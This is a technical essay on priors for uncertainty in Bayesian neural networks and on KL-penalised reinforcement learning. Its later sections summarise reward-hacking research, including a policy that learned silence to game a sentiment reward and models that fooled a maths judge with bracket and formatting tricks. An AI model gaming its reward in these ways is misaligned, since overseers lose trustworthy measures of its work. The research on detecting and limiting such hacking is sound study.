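D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that Bayes' rule does not guarantee this pattern. Their counterexample has only two hypotheses, which differ at every input. Data from a small region show which one is right, so the uncertainty disappears everywhere, even far from the data. If the hospital considered only two rules, 0.1 units per kilogram and 0.2 units per kilogram, a few adult records would show which was right, and the software would be certain of the dose for a baby weighing one kilogram.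 In the original dosing example, f₁ and f₂ both remained possible only because they agreed on every adult.

D'Angelo and Henning tested whether enough of the many functions a neural network can represent would disagree on inputs unlike the training data. They used infinitely wide networks, which are Gaussian processes. The posterior is exact for these networks, so any fault comes from the prior and not from an approximation.

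### Why common networks give misleading uncertainty

In a Gaussian process, the posterior variance at a new input x\* is

k(x\*, x\*) − Σ βᵢ(x\*) k(x\*, xᵢ).

The first term is the prior variance at x\*. The second is the reduction due to the data, where the weights βᵢ depend on the data points and on x\*. With a squared-exponential kernel, the first term is constant and the second shrinks with distance from the data, so uncertainty rises with that distance, as a referral system needs.

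Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network with one hidden layer, one input and no bias terms computes a straight line from the origin on each side of zero. An exact observation at input 1 therefore also fixes the output at input 1,000, reducing the posterior variance there to zero. At input −1, only two units from the data, the observation leaves the variance of an infinitely wide network's output unchanged. Bias terms weaken this effect but do not remove it. If all weights and biases have variance 1, after rescaling for width, an exact observation at 10 cuts the variance at 20 from 201.5 to about 1.5.

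D'Angelo and Henning found the same kind of mismatch on a small dataset with two clusters of points. Uncertainty did not follow the clusters in an infinitely wide ReLU network, but it did in a network with cosine activations, because that network's kernel is close to the squared-exponential. They then sampled from finite networks using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method whose samples approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough. Even moderately wide networks gave uncertainty similar to that of their infinite counterparts.

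D'Angelo and Henning also tried images, using an infinitely wide ReLU network trained to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. The most uncertain digit in the test set had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. Any imperfect detector has some overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so comparing these extremes doesn't show how often the method would fail. The squared-exponential kernel isn't a complete answer either, because they expect its link with the density of the data to weaken badly for inputs with many dimensions.

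### Knowledge that removes the warning

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that a prior that generalises well may be worse for detecting inputs unlike the training data. They fitted periodic data with two Gaussian processes, one with a squared-exponential kernel and one with a kernel that puts all its probability on periodic functions. The periodic prior roughly halved the test error, from 0.029 to 0.014, although both figures varied widely between runs. But its uncertainty also stayed low far outside the data, because under this prior every new cycle repeats the earlier ones.

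A prior that assumes a repeating pattern makes confident predictions beyond the training data, and this confidence is justified if the pattern continues. Suppose a hospital forecasts glucose with a daily cycle, using records from Monday to Friday. Its forecasts for Saturday will be confident, and they will be accurate if patients eat as they do during the week. If patients eat later at weekends, the forecasts will be wrong and nothing will flag them. This is a problem if the designer wants the prior both to supply answers for unfamiliar cases and to warn that those answers may be wrong. The hospital would then need a separate check for unfamiliar patients.

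### The context-point problem

Even a well-chosen prior helps a network only where training enforces it. A Gaussian process used without a network applies its prior at every input, but most of the methods described so far apply the prior to a network only at chosen context points. Everywhere else, the output depends on the network's architecture, its weight prior and how it extrapolates from the points it was given. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with a network whose weight prior imitates a Gaussian process within a chosen interval. Outside that interval, functions drawn from the two look different.

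Suppose the hospital draws 100 simulated children as context points at each of 10,000 training steps. If one simulated child in 10,000 is premature, about 100 premature babies will appear during training. But if the designer set the minimum age at one year, none will appear however long training runs, because new draws can cover rare cases only within the designer's range.

A reward has much the same gap. If the hospital trained on simulated children with the sensor reward, it would also leave out any child that the simulator could not produce. One practical advantage of context points is that they require only a description of the patient. Computing the sensor reward requires the patient's glucose response to each dose, which may take a simulator or a dangerous trial. A designer can therefore set a maximum dose for many more kinds of patient than they could score with the reward.

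Covering every possible input is still impossible for most systems. Ten values for each of three inputs make 1,000 combinations, which is few enough to check. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so ten values for each would make 10³⁰⁷² combinations, nearly all of which would look like static.

### Ways to choose the points

The simplest option is to enforce the prior at inputs the designer expects. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) puts a Gaussian process prior on a network that describes how a ship's state changes over time. It enforces the prior at a fixed set of points and advises choosing them from the region that typical voyages pass through. This makes good use of a small number of points, but a ship on an unusual course may leave the region where the prior applies.

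Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, create context points by adding random noise to the training inputs. To the usual data loss they add a penalty equal to the KL divergence between a wide output distribution and the network's output at the noisy inputs. They hypothesise that high uncertainty just outside the training data will spread to all inputs farther away, so the designer would not have to list them.

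Hafner and colleagues tested the noise contrastive prior on flight delays, starting with ten labelled flights and letting the model choose ten more at a time. The ordinary Bayesian network overfitted, and its predictive probabilities on test flights steadily worsened. The noise contrastive prior prevented this and reduced the prediction error, and its results were not very sensitive to the amount of noise. With all 700,000 training flights, however, the log score was 4.38 with or without the prior, and the typical error was slightly higher with the prior (24.71 against 24.59 minutes). Hafner and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates matter less when a large training set resembles the test set.

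The hypothesis about distant inputs is riskier for the hospital. If the noise in age has a standard deviation of five years, a 20-year-old's record produces a noisy copy aged two or younger only about once in 6,000 draws, and even that copy would usually have an adult's weight. Hafner and colleagues also centre the wide distribution on the original record's output, so a noisy copy aged 15 would get an adult's dose as its central estimate, with extra uncertainty around it. The extra uncertainty is useful if the software refers uncertain cases, but the estimate is dangerous if the software just gives the central dose.

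A prior can also be enforced on inputs from an entirely different source than the training data. In *Functional Space Variational Inference for Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Aided Diagnosis*, Poduval, Loya and Sethi (2020) trained a skin-lesion classifier with a prior that treats all possible sets of class probabilities as equally likely, and enforced it on both training images and images of Gaussian noise. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 7.73% with an ordinary network to 1.17%, while accuracy stayed about the same. Those figures are for ordinary test images. A separate test on strange images used uniform noise, which should be easy to detect after training on Gaussian noise. Photographs from a different camera or a new type of lesion would be a much harder test.

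In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) gave one trained network ten output layers, pushed the layers to disagree at chosen points, and compared several sources of those points. The table shows results for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the chance that an image unlike the training data gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

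| Where training encouraged disagreement | Tiny ImageNet (varied objects) | Scenes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 89.7% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 training images | 44.8% | 44.7% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 91.5% | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 90.4% | 91.6% | 94.2% |
| Textures | 89.9% | 89.5% | 95.6% |
| Shuffled pieces of training images | 84.2–86.4% | 84.7–85.9% | 87.4–90.8% |

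Encouraging disagreement on the training images was worse than guessing because it made predictions on familiar images uncertain. Using other photographs mostly helped, but the benefit depended on how well they matched the images to be detected. Texture images made the network much better at detecting textures and slightly worse at detecting scenes. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, they raised texture detection from 85.6% to 97.1% and lowered scene detection from 78.8% to 76.5%. Steger and colleagues state that their method brings no improvement if the chosen points don't cover the inputs the model will receive in deployment.

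*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) makes the prior depend on the input that needs a prediction, rather than on a fixed list of inputs. For a yes-or-no prediction, the new input multiplies a network's prior probability by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes" that the network gives for that input. A network that gives p = 0.5 gets a factor of 0.25, and one that gives p = 0.99 gets about 0.01, so this factor favours the cautious network by about 25 to 1. The training inputs contribute similar factors, but the training labels count against networks that are too cautious about familiar cases.

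To make this fast, Slavutsky and Blei train a second network to predict the right posterior for each new input. They don't have data from future shifts, so they simulate these shifts with small random samples of the training data, some of which will be unusual by chance. Their method was the most accurate of four in all six image tests, but the training sets had only 500 or 5,000 images and already included some examples of the changed images. Their main guarantee assumes that new inputs fall within the range of the training data. No random sample of adult records contains a child, so the hospital would still depend on the second network predicting a sensible posterior for inputs far outside its own training data.

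Designers can also check a trained model by generating inputs on which it is confident and seeing whether they resemble the training data, as D'Angelo and Henning suggest. The hospital could generate imaginary patients for whom all the sampled functions agree on a dose. If many of these patients were children or had impossible body weights, the referral rule would be unsafe, even if it had passed every test on a prepared list of strange patients.

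### When averaging does worse than a single network

A system that can't refer every unfamiliar case to someone else also has to predict well on some of them. The most careful test of this with Bayesian networks gave a surprising result. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on 512 specialised chips to approximate the exact posterior as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, this took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They tested the network on normal images and on the same images with noise, blur and other corruptions.

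| Method | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 70.91% |
| One ordinary network | 83.44% | 71.04% |
| Ensemble of 50 ordinary networks | 88.49% | 76.99% |
| Mean-field approximation | 86.45% | 75.40% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | 89.32% | 78.80% |

HMC was the most accurate method in the table on normal images but the least accurate on corrupted ones, where cruder approximations to the same posterior did better. Although its predictions on unusual images were poor, its uncertainty was still a reasonable indication that an image was unusual, and was slightly better than the ensemble's at identifying images from two other datasets.

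*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) studies cases where the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. On the most heavily pixelated images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) got 44% right and a single maximum a posteriori (MAP) network got 69%, although the pictures were still easy to recognise.

Their simplest explanation uses handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weight attached to it is always multiplied by zero and never affects the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, that weight's posterior is the same as its prior. A MAP network sets the weight to zero, the most probable value, but each network drawn from the posterior has a random one. Suppose 100 such pixels feed into a hidden unit, each with a weight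 whose standard deviation is 0.1. If a corrupted image sets all of them to 1, the unit's input doesn't change in the MAP network, but in a network drawn from the posterior it changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.

Averaging many networks does not cancel these random changes, because networks are nonlinear. If a ReLU unit's input should be 0 and the random change has a standard deviation of 1, the unit's average output is about 0.4 instead of 0. The changes would average out in a model that is linear in its weights, so Bayesian linear regression and Gaussian process regression avoid the problem. Ordinary ensembles mostly avoid it too, because they average MAP networks, each of which has learned to ignore the black pixels.

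Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with any exact linear relationship among the training inputs. If the hospital records a patient's weight in both kilograms and pounds, the two always match in training, so the training data don't determine how the network should respond when they don't match. A typing error in one of them would then make the prediction depend on weights that came straight from the prior. The problem also appears with small datasets, which leave many input directions without data. With 50 training digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and the MAP network 66.4%, but with 1,000 both reached about 90%.

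The sampled networks disagree about a lit corner pixel because the training data never tested their response to it, and they would disagree about a child for the same reason. This disagreement is a useful warning for the child, who may need a different dose, but harmful for the digit, which is as readable as before. The training data can't distinguish these cases, so the designer has to distinguish them through the prior.

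### A prior that ignores what never varied

Changing the shape of the weight prior did not solve the problem. Izmailov and colleagues tried several families, including heavy-tailed ones, and none matched the MAP network on every kind of corruption. They therefore designed a prior for the first layer's weights that uses the training inputs but not their labels:

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. The prior allows large weights in directions where the inputs vary a lot and keeps weights close to zero in directions where the inputs do not vary. If ε is 0.0001, each black pixel's weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. Lighting up 100 of them changes the hidden unit's input by about 0.1, a tenth as much as before.

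This prior, called EmpCov, made a fully connected network on digits and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 more robust to most corruptions, and often as robust as ordinary ensembles. But a convolutional network on digits needed a further prior, and on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, HMC still did worse than the MAP network. EmpCov also didn't help when ten added pixels revealed the correct digit in training but not in testing. Those pixels varied a great deal in training, so the prior allowed large weights on them. A fully connected network scored 86.95% with EmpCov and 90.83% with the ordinary Gaussian prior.

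EmpCov could do harm in the hospital even when it works as designed. Suppose each record has a field that is 1 for a child and 0 for an adult. The field is 0 in every training record, so EmpCov pushes the field's weights towards zero, and the field has almost no effect on the network's output. The sampled functions would then largely agree on giving a child the same output as an adult with the same other measurements, and the software might not call a doctor. EmpCov encodes the assumption that anything constant in training is irrelevant, which is reasonable for corner pixels but dangerous for a field that identifies children.

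### Later studies and larger networks

*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) trained Bayesian networks on some regions of a simple function and tested them on the others. HMC with ReLU units did not show the expected rise in uncertainty in the unseen regions, which fits D'Angelo and Henning's argument. Unlike in the image experiments, however, its predictions there were more accurate than those of many methods that need less computation. Such a simple function may have few of the constant directions that caused problems with images.

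HMC may also miss parts of the posterior. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) argues that it cannot adequately explore the many separate regions of high probability in a network's posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked for this by comparing independent runs. Some weights differed between runs, but a standard test found little difference for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10. The runs could still have missed the same regions.

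Samplers that need less compute have improved since then. In *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) write each weight matrix as a product of several matrices, which makes the sampled networks more varied. They report better results than earlier samplers on image tasks, including tests on unfamiliar data. This is encouraging for practice, but it doesn't show that the exact posterior would be robust, since the methods that needed less compute were already more robust in the 2021 experiments.

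Exact checks remain difficult for large networks. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes Monte Carlo sampling as mainly suitable for small models, where it serves as a reference for faster methods. A hospital with a large network would have to use one of those faster methods, which are least accurate on inputs unlike the training data, where the prior matters most. In Izmailov and colleagues' long runs, the ensemble of 50 networks chose the same class as HMC for 91.5% of normal images but only 79.3% of corrupted ones.

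## A reference policy as a prior in reinforcement learning

Most of the priors so far required a designer to write something down, such as a kernel, a rule or a cost function. Developers of language models often use a prior that nobody wrote by hand, which is the model before reinforcement learning. Its behavior comes mostly from pretraining on text. This model is the reference policy, and developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the new policy departs from it. Gans's three-response example used such a penalty, with weight λ.

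For any prompt, the reference policy gives each possible answer a probability. Multiplying these probabilities across prompts gives a probability for any function that assigns one answer to each prompt, so the reference policy is a simple prior over functions. Unlike a Gaussian process, this prior treats the answers to different prompts as independent, even when the prompts are similar.

### Why the penalty is a Bayesian update

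Let π₀(x) be the probability that the reference policy gives answer x to some prompt, π(x) the probability under the policy in training, and r(x) the reward. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence turns this into

Σ π(x) [r(x) + β log π₀(x) − β log π(x)].

Now define a new distribution

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

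where Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) + β log π₀(x) = β log π\*(x) + β log Z. Substituting this into the sum leaves

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π\*. This is Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood and the trained policy as the posterior.

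*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses this result to explain why the penalty matters. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, even if the reward is perfect, so a storytelling model would produce the same story every time. The Bayesian view also separates failures where the designer specifies the wrong posterior from failures where training doesn't reach the right one.

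Strict rules fit the same formula. For a rule against swearing, the likelihood is 0 for answers that contain a swear word and 1 for all others. The posterior then assigns zero probability to the forbidden answers and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

### The prior as an extra reward

The expanded sum also shows how closely the prior and the reward are related. It equals

E_π[r(x) + β log π₀(x)] + β H(π)

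where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more answers. The prior therefore acts as an extra reward of β log π₀(x). A designer could drop the reference policy, start from a prior that treats all answers equally, add β log π₀(x) to every reward, and have the same best policy. A designer could also drop the reward and use π\* itself as the prior.

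This lets us convert errors in the reference policy into equivalent errors in the reward. A reference policy that makes a bad answer ten times too likely has the same effect as adding β ln 10, or about 2.3β, to that answer's reward. Giving an answer zero probability has the same effect as giving it a reward of minus infinity.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 10. The first two rewards are correct, but the third answer is worthless.

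| β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 88.0% | 11.9% | 0.06% | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 83.8% | 15.3% | 0.84% | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 45.4% | 13.7% | 40.9% | 4.82 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.98% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

At β = 2, the prior keeps the probability of the worthless third answer below 1%, and the true reward rises slightly. At β = 1, that probability is 41%. The prior then adds −0.1, −2.3 and −9.2 to the three scores, giving 0.9, −0.3 and 0.8, so the first and third answers are almost equally likely. If the reference policy had given the third answer a probability of 0.001, with the increase taken from the second answer, the third answer's probability at β = 1 would have been 87%. Raising its reward from 10 to 12.3 would have had nearly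 the same effect.

The reference policy helps here only because its errors differ from the reward's, not because it is a prior. It rarely gives the third answer, and the reasons are unrelated to the fault that makes the reward rate that answer too highly. If both had shared a mistake, for example because the same careless annotators wrote the training answers and provided the reward scores, the reference policy would have offered much less protection.

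Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence in *Agentic Monte Carlo* to improve models whose weights they can't change because the developer offers access only over the internet. They run 15 attempts at a task in parallel, and a smaller model predicts the reward each will earn. At chosen steps, the software drops weak attempts and copies promising ones. If the predictions are accurate, the result approaches a sample from the posterior as the number of attempts grows.

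With GPT-5.1 as the prior, this raised the average score from 0.52 to 0.54 on online shopping and from 0.53 to 0.60 on science tasks, compared with picking the best of 15 independent attempts, but lowered it from 0.89 to 0.79 on a crafting game. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's attempts at the game were so good and so similar that the software discarded some of the successful ones. Sampling well from the posterior doesn't protect against a bad reward. A perfect sampler at β = 1 would still give the worthless third answer 41% of the time.

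### Goals written as priors over outcomes

Some theories of decision-making have no separate reward. Control as inference puts an agent, its preferences and its environment into one probabilistic model, and treats choosing an action as inference in that model. As Korbak and colleagues describe it, active inference generalises this to minimising the KL divergence from a distribution that represents the desired behaviour. The goal is then a prior over outcomes. The hospital could specify, for example, that 95% of glucose readings fall inside the target range. But if p is the goal distribution and π the distribution of outcomes that the policy brings about, minimising KL(π ‖ p) means maximising E_π[log p(x)] + H(π), so log p(x) is still a reward. It is higher for a reading inside the range than for one outside it by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, so this goal has the same fault as the sensor reward.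 The formulation does add the entropy term H(π), which prevents the collapse onto one answer. Taken literally, the goal also makes 95% of readings in range better than 100%.

Korbak and colleagues go further and ask whether reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for language models. They point to generative distributional control, which minimises the KL divergence from the target to the policy rather than from the policy to the target. This method isn't equivalent to maximising a reward, yet it gets comparable results. That supports their view that matching a distribution matters more than maximising a reward, but the designer still has to specify the target distribution, and the method doesn't correct errors in it.

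### Reward errors with light and heavy tails

In the three-answer example, a larger β suppressed the worthless answer. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that even a very tight limit on the KL divergence may fail if the reward can be extremely wrong. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

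A policy can raise its expected reward by about 1 by giving answers with a reward error of t about once in every t attempts. How far this moves it from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence, depends on how rare those answers are under the reference policy. The table compares a heavy tail, where their probability is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e⁻ᵗ. In both cases, the relative probabilities of all other answers stay the same as under the reference policy.

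| Size of the error, t | How often the policy uses it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the divergence from the reference policy needed for a given gain in proxy reward falls towards zero as the errors become larger. A policy can therefore gain any amount of proxy reward while staying as close to the reference policy as the designer likes. It behaves normally almost all the time, so its true value hardly changes, and the extra reward comes from rare answers that the reward model scores far too highly. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

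With light tails, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the gain in reward. If the error is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard Gaussian, and the reward is exact except for answers within one unit of average quality, where it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But nearly all the answers with extremely high rewards are close to average quality and have large positive errors. Raising the reward threshold for choosing answers therefore never pushes their average quality much above 1.

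Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts generated by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly Gaussian, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched for text that Starling would score too highly. Using the best result 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 and the expected reward by less than 0.03.

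These results suggest that the most extreme failure was unlikely with those two models, but they don't cover all possible text or later reward models. Earlier work found that optimising hard against a reward model makes true quality fall. If light tails are typical, the likely cause of that fall is that the reward model's errors are not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues therefore conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback works as well as it does.

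A bounded reward removes heavy tails but can introduce a new error. For example, an agent that trades shares with a capped reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Staying close to an imitator

The reference policy can also be wrong. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that when the reference policy is a Bayesian imitator, keeping a policy close to it doesn't ensure that the policy will avoid anything a trustworthy person would never do. A developer may hope that it does, because language models learn by imitating human writing.

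Suppose a doctor never gives a child more than M. An imitator starts by treating every overdose rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then sees 998 safe doses. By Bayes' rule, it now puts the probability of overdosing the next child at 1 in 1,000, because no finite record can rule overdoses out. The imitator is close to the doctor, with KL(doctor ‖ imitator) of about 0.001. A policy that overdoses one child in 1,000 matches the imitator exactly, but its KL divergence from the doctor is infinite, because the doctor's probability of an overdose is zero.

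The problem is worse in new situations. Suppose the imitator gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that, once the hospital has treated its first premature baby, the doctor will give every child twice the maximum dose. The records contain no premature babies, so they provide no evidence against this hypothesis. After the first premature baby, a policy that follows it has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however many children it treats. The divergence comes from the switch to overdosing, because after a few overdoses the imitator also gives a high probability to more of them.

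Cohen and colleagues proved a general version for an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more prior probability. After any event that has never happened before, some policy gets close to the maximum reward while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below a bound. That bound depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the event, and not directly on how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only because the simplest events will already have happened, and this raises the bound extremely slowly.

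No real system is this ideal imitator, so they also ran an experiment. The language model Mixtral played a student, and a policy with Mixtral as its reference played the teacher. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the reward. Each conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student said nothing in response, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget early in the conversation, and staying silent after that used little more because Mixtral assigns high probability to a pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the teacher could do this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the original model's teaching over the trained teacher's in 89% of comparisons at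 20 nats and 85% at 10.

A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to adopt behaviour that the reference policy shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the policy was closer to the imitator than to the people it imitates. The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little. It doesn't test the whole theory, because silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to earning a high reward. But it shows why developers should look at the total KL divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token. Lengthening the conversations on the same total budget lowered the average but did not make silence less frequent.

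Their proposed fix is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every model of the doctor that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models give a dose of 5 units probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and a dose of 6 units probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The pessimistic imitator gives the two doses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time. If one of the plausible models is correct, no action gets more probability than the doctor would give it. A policy close to this imitator is then at least as close to the doctor, and can't take an action that the doctor would never take.

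Like the referral rule in the dosing example, this can fail if all the plausible models are wrong. Cohen and colleagues could not test it because nobody knows how to compute it for a large model. They hesitate to recommend a small set of networks as a substitute when mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Penalising changes in the states a policy reaches

The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in the same state, but small differences in actions can add up over time. If an insulin pump gives slightly too little at every step, each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose may be far too high by evening.

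Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. These frequencies form the policy's occupancy measure, and they are the visit counts from the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, rescaled to add up to one. Laidlaw and colleagues also replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which is the sum of μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) over all states and actions, minus one, where μ is the new policy's occupancy measure and μ₀ is the reference policy's.

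The χ² divergence penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the KL divergence from the reference policy is only 3.1, while the χ² divergence is about 1,670. The χ² divergence also closes the loophole in the heavy-tailed table, because the divergence needed for the same gain would rise from about 10 to about 1,000 as the errors grew, instead of falling towards zero.

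Their theorem assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ under the reference policy. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations under that policy, it states that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)).

If ρ = 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations when the χ² divergence is 1. When the divergence is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. A proxy that works well for normal behaviour is much easier to write than one that works everywhere, but the designer needs some ratings of the true reward to estimate ρ.

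Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in several simulations. In the glucose task, the true reward measured the patient's health, while the proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. In the chatbot task, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The table shows true rewards (higher is better), with the first two columns in thousands.

| Training method | Glucose control | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Chatbot |
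|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | – |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | – |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | – |

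In the glucose task, penalising actions prevented the disaster but gave no improvement over the reference policy. Penalising both states and actions achieved most of the improvement that the true reward would have allowed. Most of this gain came from including states, since switching from KL to χ² added only a little. However, the table makes every penalty look better than it would in practice, because it shows each one at the strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer can't normally measure.

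The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because the reply is one action and nothing follows it. They differ for agents that use tools over many steps, because an early action changes the situations the agent meets later.

### Newer alternatives to a fixed penalty

A fixed penalty also limits useful learning, and some developers have dropped it for tasks where a program can check the answers. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise the size of the training gradient instead. They suggest that hacked rewards tend to be sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy loses most of the reward. Penalising large gradients steers training towards flatter regions, where they expect the reward to be more accurate.

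They compared the methods on small Qwen 2.5 models. The chat columns show how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. The maths columns show how many test answers were correct, though another small language model judged the answers during training.

| Method | Chat, 1.5B | Chat, 3B | Maths, 0.5B | Maths, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
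| No penalty | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the models learned to fool the maths judge with tricks such as extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9%. The gradient penalty did best throughout. Ackermann and colleagues warn that this penalty could make hacking worse if a reward had a broad, flat region of wrong answers, though they didn't see this happen.

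They also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. In theory, the best policy after i resets is the same as the best policy under the original reference with a penalty of β/i. In practice, no fixed β matched the resets on a summarisation task with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The exchange between prior and reward therefore holds for the best policy, but the policy that training reaches also depends on how training proceeds.

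*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines resets with a gated KL penalty for image generators. The penalty applies only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks most suspicious, meaning that the training reward ranks them much higher than two other reward models do. The method also gives more credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group. For two tasks, the table shows the score that training optimised and an estimate of human preference that training did not use.

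| Method | Text in images: task score | Text in images: preference | Complex scenes: task score | Complex scenes: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO learned the tasks about as well as training with no penalty did, and lost much less quality. The ordinary KL penalty still gave the best preference scores, so the choice between them depends on how much the designer trusts the task score. Gating also fails if all the reward models make the same mistake, because none of them would flag the image.

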